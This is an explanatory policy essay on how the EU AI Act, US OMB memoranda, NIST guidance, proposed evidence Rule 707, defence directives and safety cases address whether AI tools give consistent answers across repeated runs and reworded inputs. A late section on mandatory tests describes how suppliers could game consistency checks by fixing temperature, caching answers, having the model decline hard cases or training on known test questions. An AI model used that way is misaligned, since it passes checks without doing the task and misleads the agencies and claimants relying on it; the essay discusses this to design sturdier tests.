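### The EU AI Act

The AI Act's list of high-risk uses includes deciding who qualifies for public benefits, helping examine asylum applications, and helping judges research facts and law or apply the law to a case. A supplier can avoid the high-risk label if its tool only performs a narrow procedural task or prepares material for somebody else's assessment, and poses no significant risk to people's rights. Transcribing a hearing is probably exempt. A summary of an asylum interview is harder to classify, because it is preparatory work that can change the decision. The European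 Commission has published draft guidelines on classifying such systems, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss. The Act doesn't bind the British tribunals and caseworkers described earlier, and it excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

The European Commission's *Article 15* requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and to "perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle". The consistency requirement applies to those three properties, not to individual answers. A benefits tool that was right on 90% of claims every month would perform consistently in accuracy, even if a second run would have changed the result for many of the claimants. Suppliers must declare accuracy figures in their instructions for use, but Article 15 doesn't require them to declare how often answers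 change.

Another paragraph of the article is more useful to regulators because it requires systems to be as resilient as possible to "errors, faults or inconsistencies", particularly those that arise from interaction with people. Two claimants describing the same facts in different words would be an example of such interaction. Article 9 also requires suppliers to test against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that they have set in advance. A supplier could set a threshold of 99% agreement between answers to reworded versions of a claim, but it could also set one only for average accuracy.

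*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identified legal shortcomings in the Act's robustness provisions. The text of the Act presents one difficulty, because it leaves the methods of measurement to benchmarks that the Commission is supposed to encourage. According to the Future of Privacy Forum (2026), the Commission has yet to issue guidelines on risk management and quality management. For most public service and court uses, the supplier assesses its own system before selling it, so a weak metric could go unnoticed until a national regulator investigated.

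The EU has also given suppliers more time to comply. Regulation 2026/1744, known as the AI Omnibus, amended the Act and took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. For the uses on the Act's list, it postponed the high-risk duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, it postponed them from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. A ministry that buys a benefits tool in December 2026 can ask for consistency results in its contract, but Article 15 does not yet oblige the supplier to meet any standard.

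### US rules for agencies that use or buy AI

The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets testing duties for US federal agencies in memoranda, one of which, M-25-21, covers "high-impact" AI. Under the definition quoted in the National Law Review, a use is high-impact if the output is a "principal basis" for decisions that significantly affect rights or safety. A tool that recommends refusing a benefit would normally meet this definition. An agency could argue that a tool that only summarizes the case file doesn't, because the official also has the file, but an official in a hurry may rely mainly on the summary.

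Before deploying high-impact AI, an agency must run tests that simulate expected real-world outcomes, according to Mondaq. A careful agency could read this to include the different ways claimants write, but an agency that ran each test case once in tidy English could also plausibly claim to have complied. OMB's memorandum also requires a plan to stop using the AI when it "is not performing at an appropriate level", but lets the agency decide what level is appropriate. Agencies must abandon the AI if they can't reduce the risks properly.

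Agencies had 365 days to document their compliance. They can grant waivers, but must report them to OMB and disclose them publicly, according to JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies*. Outsiders can therefore find out when an agency has waived a required practice, but not necessarily how well it carried out the others.

Two further memoranda cover purchasing. OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) tells agencies to buy "effective and trustworthy" AI quickly and at a reasonable cost. The OECD's *OMB AI Acquisition Guidance (M-25-22)* (2026) lists the memorandum's main provisions as a preference for American products, duties to manage risk, and protections that let systems work together. OMB's newer memorandum, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (M-26-04, 2025),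 is specifically about language models. It requires contracts to include two "Unbiased AI Principles", truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their policies, and had to give staff a way to report outputs that break the principles.

GovCIO's *White House Releases New Guidance Expanding Federal AI Oversight* reports that suppliers have to provide documents that include benchmark scores for accuracy and bias. These scores can hide inconsistency. A model that favoured one party's position in half of its runs and the other party's in the rest could look perfectly neutral on average. Staff would report some of the slanted answers, but each employee normally sees only one run. Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* points out that the memorandum only requires disclosure and bans no model. An agency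 can also ask for agreement rates, and requiring them in a contract would probably be the quickest way to get them.

### Guidance on how to evaluate models

Most agencies will look to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) for testing methods. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation released a draft of NIST AI 800-2, on automated benchmark tests, in January 2026. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST describes the practices as preliminary and voluntary, and invited comments until 31 March. NIST does not seem to have published a final version.

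In Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and their co-authors say the draft discusses the number of runs per question and sensitivity to prompts, but presents the number of runs mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. They want repeated runs, reworded prompts and deliberate faults to be a fundamental part of the protocol. They also want testers to report how much results vary on each task and whether a claim about performance assumes that a person will check the output. The researchers were recommending their own framework, but they are right that repeated runs do more than make an average precise.

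A second NIST publication, AI 800-3, makes the statistics behind this clearer. NIST's *New Report* distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the particular questions in a test, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider population of similar questions. If testers draw n questions at random and run each one R times, the standard formulas for the variance of the two estimates are

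benchmark accuracy: W / (nR)

generalized accuracy: (B + W/R) / n

where W is the average variance between runs of the same question and B is the variance between questions. For the two systems described earlier, each with an average accuracy of 90%, System A has W = 0 and B = 0.09, because it always gets the same cases right. System B has W = 0.09 and B = 0. With 100 cases and one run each, the standard error of generalized accuracy is 3 percentage points for both. Ten runs per case reduce it to about 1 point for System B but leave it at 3 for System A. A tribunal that tested A would have to find more cases.

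NIST gives an example using real results from 22 models, a group of which averaged about 83% on each of two sets of reasoning problems. One set had word problems about small tables, and the other asked whether arguments were logically valid. Results on the same question varied more from run to run for the logic problems than for the table problems. A buyer who saw only the averages would have had no reason to treat the tasks differently.

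NIST's statistical method can measure run-to-run consistency, but nobody has to use it. An international network of government AI institutes took a similar approach in its July 2026 best practice document (NAAIMES, 2026), which leaves agent reliability to other publications, including the NIST draft and the paper by Rabanser and colleagues. NIST has since drafted a framework for organisations that want to design their own evaluations. According to ANSI (2026), the framework applies to language models and agents as well as older systems. A benefits office could use it to plan the kind of test described in the previous section, but would have to decide for itself to include reworded claims.

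### AI output as evidence in court

In US federal courts, Federal Rule of Evidence 702 requires an expert's opinion to rest on sufficient facts and on reliable methods, reliably applied to the case. The rule doesn't clearly apply when someone without expertise presents a program's output. Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026) gives the example of a police officer who testifies that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the perpetrator. According to the law professor Jeffrey Bellin, no current rule squarely prevents this.

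Proposed Rule 707 would close the gap by applying the tests in Rule 702 to the output itself. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules published it for comment in August 2025. Many people thought the original term, "machine-generated", was too broad. National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports that a trial lawyers' association feared it would cover location data and surveillance footage that courts routinely accept. Others disagreed about whether a party should always have to call an expert.

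In May 2026, the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) revised the rule but decided not to send it out for another round of comments. The committee now prefers a version limited to artificial intelligence that would ordinarily require a party to provide an expert. In exceptional cases, the party could rely on other proof, such as convincing validation tests showing a low error rate. The party would also have to notify the other side in advance.

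Of these documents, the draft note accompanying the rule comes closest to a consistency test. Under the note, judges should consider whether someone can reproduce or audit the output, whether tests have validated the process in circumstances similar to the case, and whether the opposing party and independent evaluators have access to the system. The note adds that the opposing party might discredit the output by showing "prior inconsistencies", as a lawyer can with an absent witness's statements.

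The most direct way to find such inconsistencies is to run the tool again. If it names the defendant in 90% of runs and somebody else in the rest, an opponent who runs it ten times has a 65% chance of seeing at least one different answer. With 30 runs, the chance is 96%. The judge would need to see all 30 runs, because a lawyer who reported only a contradictory one would make the tool look much worse than it is.

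Reproducibility is a weaker safeguard, because a program that always gives the same answer to the same question might still name a different suspect when the question is slightly reworded. Rewording the question would reveal this, and is perhaps the closest a lawyer can get to cross-examining a program. The committee doubted that the hearsay rule would help, because that rule relies on cross-examination. Bellin disagrees and proposes a solution based on hearsay.

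Rule 707 may never take effect. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that any version was more than three years away. Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026) reports that speakers at expert panels in October struggled to distinguish AI-generated conclusions from ordinary uses of software. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* later described officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project. Even if adopted, the rule would cover evidence that the parties offer, not a judge's own questions to a model, such as those Judge Newsom disclosed.

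### Defence policy

The US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 governs autonomy in weapons. The 2023 version requires designs that let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Developers must verify the hardware and software, and military testers must try the weapon in realistic conditions to show that it works as expected against an enemy who adapts. The design must also make failures unlikely and limit their harm. Senior officials must approve many autonomous weapons before development begins and again before troops receive them.

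Realistic weapons testing normally involves repeated trials in varied conditions, so this directive comes closer to requiring evidence of consistency than Article 15 does. But it applies to weapons, so it doesn't cover a language model that summarises a threat report for the officer who then chooses a target, even though that summary may matter just as much. The general rules for federal agencies don't fill this gap, because M-25-21 and M-26-04 both make exceptions for national security systems.

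In a January 2026 strategy memorandum, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called for the newest AI models to reach military users within 30 days of public release. That leaves ample time for automated tests, since software can run thousands of prompts overnight, but little time for specialists to write equivalent versions of staff questions, check the answers and observe how officers use them.

The British Ministry of Defence's ethical principles of 2022 call for AI-enabled systems to be demonstrably reliable, robust and secure. JSP 936, its directive on dependable AI, turns those principles into duties for the teams that develop and use such systems. NATO's members agreed on a similar principle in 2021, that AI should have well-defined uses and be tested within those uses throughout its life. This would rule out approving a model for general use because it did well on one task. Neither the British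 nor the NATO principle sets a minimum rate at which a model's answers must agree across repeated runs or rewordings.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Defense Department

In early 2026, a disagreement became public over who decides what a model is reliable enough to do. Anthropic, which makes Claude, had a defence contract worth up to $200 million. Its terms prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. Hegseth's January memorandum called for AI contracts to allow "any lawful use", and the department asked Anthropic to drop both restrictions.

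Anthropic refused, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in a public statement on 26 February that current models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and would put soldiers and civilians at risk. He said the company had offered to work with the department to improve the models' reliability. He accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, but said a company could decline to supply a product for a use it considered unsafe.

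The department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, replied that it had no interest in illegal mass surveillance or in autonomous weapons without human involvement. It objected to a supplier setting the terms. On this view, Congress, the courts and the chain of command already limit what the armed forces may do, and a commander shouldn't have to worry that a company will object to a lawful operation. President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk. Anthropic sued in March. A federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures, but an appeals court in Washington declined in April to suspend a designation made under a separate law.

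Neither side gave a failure rate in its statement, so the exchange did little to establish how reliable the model was. Amodei's objection to autonomous weapons would weaken if testing showed that a system worked, but his objection to mass surveillance would not, since a perfectly reliable system would be better at surveillance. The department's argument about authority doesn't depend on reliability, though an armed force with the right to decide on a use may still lack the evidence to decide well.

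Each side also has information that the other needs. A developer sees how its model fails across many customers, and the department knows the conditions in which its forces would use the model. A contract could require them to share test results while keeping operational details secret, and could leave the decision to the department, but that wouldn't satisfy a company that objects to the use itself.

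### Developers' safety frameworks and state laws

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind publish frameworks for deciding whether a model is safe to release. The frameworks are based largely on thresholds for dangerous capabilities, such as helping to make biological weapons, breaking into computer networks or speeding up AI research. If a model approaches a threshold, the developer is supposed to add safeguards or limit access.

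Testers check a model against these thresholds by trying to find the most it can do, not how often it fails at ordinary work. A model can stay well below every danger threshold and still be far too erratic for a court, so a developer's statement that a model has passed its safety framework is little evidence that it is fit for court work.

California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires the largest AI developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents. An auditor checking compliance would learn whether a developer had followed its own procedures on those risks, but wouldn't normally examine whether a county's benefits tool treats two wordings of the same claim alike.

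Local rules on automated decisions come closer to addressing consistency. New York City requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to have an independent bias audit each year. The auditor compares average selection rates or scores for different groups by sex and ethnicity. This can expose a tool that consistently disadvantages one group, but a tool that accepted an applicant on one run and rejected her on the next could still pass if such changes balanced out within each group. Running the tool twice for every applicant in the audit sample would reveal the problem with little extra work.

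### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a stated use in a stated setting. British defence standards have required safety cases for years, and industries such as nuclear power and railways use them too. The argument starts with a claim about the whole system and divides that claim into smaller ones until each is specific enough for a test or document to support.

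For the benefits tool described in the previous section, the main claim might be that the office can safely use it to order the queue, provided that a caseworker reads every claim. This could depend on four narrower claims:

- The tool rarely makes a severe error on files like those the office receives.
- It does about equally well whether claimants type on a phone, use an interpreter or get help from an adviser.
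- Caseworkers catch most of the severe errors that it makes.
- The office will notice if the supplier changes the model.

Repeated runs and reworded files provide evidence for the second claim, and help with the fourth by showing how much variation is normal. In the earlier example, the tool was right only 79.6% of the time with the two worst wordings, just below the office's 80% minimum. The second claim would therefore fail, even if average accuracy were good. The office would have to improve the form or narrow the main claim to exclude people who use a phone or an interpreter.

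The structure also shows how evidence about the tool and its reviewers fits together. Suppose an improved version makes no severe errors on 600 new files, which puts the upper limit on its rate at 0.5%. Supervisors then insert 100 severe errors into caseworkers' queues, and the caseworkers miss 20. The upper limit on their miss rate is about 28%, so the limit on severe errors that get past both is

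0.005 × 0.28 = 0.0014

or 0.14% of claims. Each limit has 95% confidence, so the office can have at least 90% confidence that both hold. The calculation also assumes that the inserted errors are as easy to notice as the tool's real ones. A reviewer who challenged the safety case should concentrate on that assumption, because supervisors may insert obvious mistakes when the tool's own mistakes are mostly omissions.

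A safety case can also become a way to justify a decision already made. In 2006 an RAF Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the team preparing its safety case had missed serious dangers, and that a widespread assumption that the aircraft was safe had undermined their work. High benchmark scores could similarly lead people to assume that a language model is safe. Having someone outside the project try to disprove each claim is a better safeguard than a longer document.

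### Whether consistency tests should be mandatory

The best argument for compulsory tests is that the people who suffer from inconsistency can't detect it. An asylum seeker sees one decision, and usually doesn't know that a second run of the model might have produced a summary that included her arrest. A supplier also has little reason to publish a low agreement rate if its competitors publish only accuracy. Princeton's researchers draw a comparison with aviation, where a system has to meet reliability targets before it enters service, and those targets depend on how bad its failures would be.

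A consistency test doesn't need an answer key, so cost is a weaker objection than it may first appear. The test in the previous section took 16,000 calls, which would cost $800 at an assumed five cents each. Specialists would also have to check that the 1,600 versions of the claims stated the same facts, which would take 80 hours at three minutes each. The total would be a considerable expense for a small county, though a modest one for a national agency. A state could pay for a shared set of reworded claims, but each county would still have to run them through its own templates and settings.

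The expense could be much harder to bear in court. The National Law Review reports that critics of Rule 707 warned it would require costly experts and favour parties with more money. Under the rule, a poor defendant might be unable to pay for an expert to support helpful AI evidence. Without any rule, though, the same defendant might have to pay for an expert to attack the prosecution's evidence. Requiring whoever offers the output to supply a set of repeated runs would put most of the cost on the party that chose to use the tool.

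A more serious problem is that suppliers could game the requirements. If a law required only that identical runs agree, a supplier could lower the temperature to 0, which experiments by Feng and colleagues showed can make answers depend more on wording. A supplier could also store answers to common questions or have the model decline anything difficult. A tool that refused every claim would pass any test of agreement. A useful requirement would therefore have to cover repeated runs, rewordings, refusals and accuracy together, and include cases in which a changed fact should change the answer.

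Suppliers could still train a model on the test questions if they knew them. NIST has started a programme that evaluates models on data their developers have not seen, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. The programme will initially focus on models that process images as well as text, so it doesn't yet help a court choose a summarising tool. An agency can also write unseen questions from its own recent files, as long as it keeps those files from the supplier until after the test.

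Consistency tests are less intrusive than the disclosures that courts may demand, because a tester only has to submit prompts and compare the answers. Some suppliers will still say that testing would expose trade secrets. National Law Review's *Ai Forensic Tools* (2026) notes that the makers of forensic tools are reluctant to reveal how they work, and expects hearings under Rule 707 to demand error rates, validation studies and details of training data. The risk of misuse is a better reason to keep some details private. If an office published the phrases that keep a claim from being flagged, dishonest claimants could copy them, and an enemy could exploit published sentences that change a military planning tool's advice. The office can publish agreement rates without the wordings, and an armed force could give its results to an independent inspector with security clearance.

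The hardest objection to answer is that compulsory consistency tests could give false assurance. Caseworkers who see a certificate showing 99% agreement might stop checking the tool's output, even though the tool could be repeating the same mistake. Officials might also treat meeting the legal minimum as proof that a tool is safe for uses nobody tested. Nobody seems to have shown that compulsory tests reduce wrong decisions, or what rate of agreement would be high enough. A single legal pass mark would be particularly hard to defend, because a tool that sorts a queue and one that refuses asylum claims need very different limits.

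These objections are stronger against a universal pass mark than against a duty to measure and disclose. A government could require agencies to test any tool that substantially influences decisions about people's rights, publish the results by type of case and wording, and explain how they chose their own pass mark. A claimant's lawyer could then challenge a pass mark that was too low. Simple uses, such as searching for a form, could be exempt. The duty would work best if it fell on the agency as well as the supplier, because only the agency can test the tool with its own instructions, files and staff.
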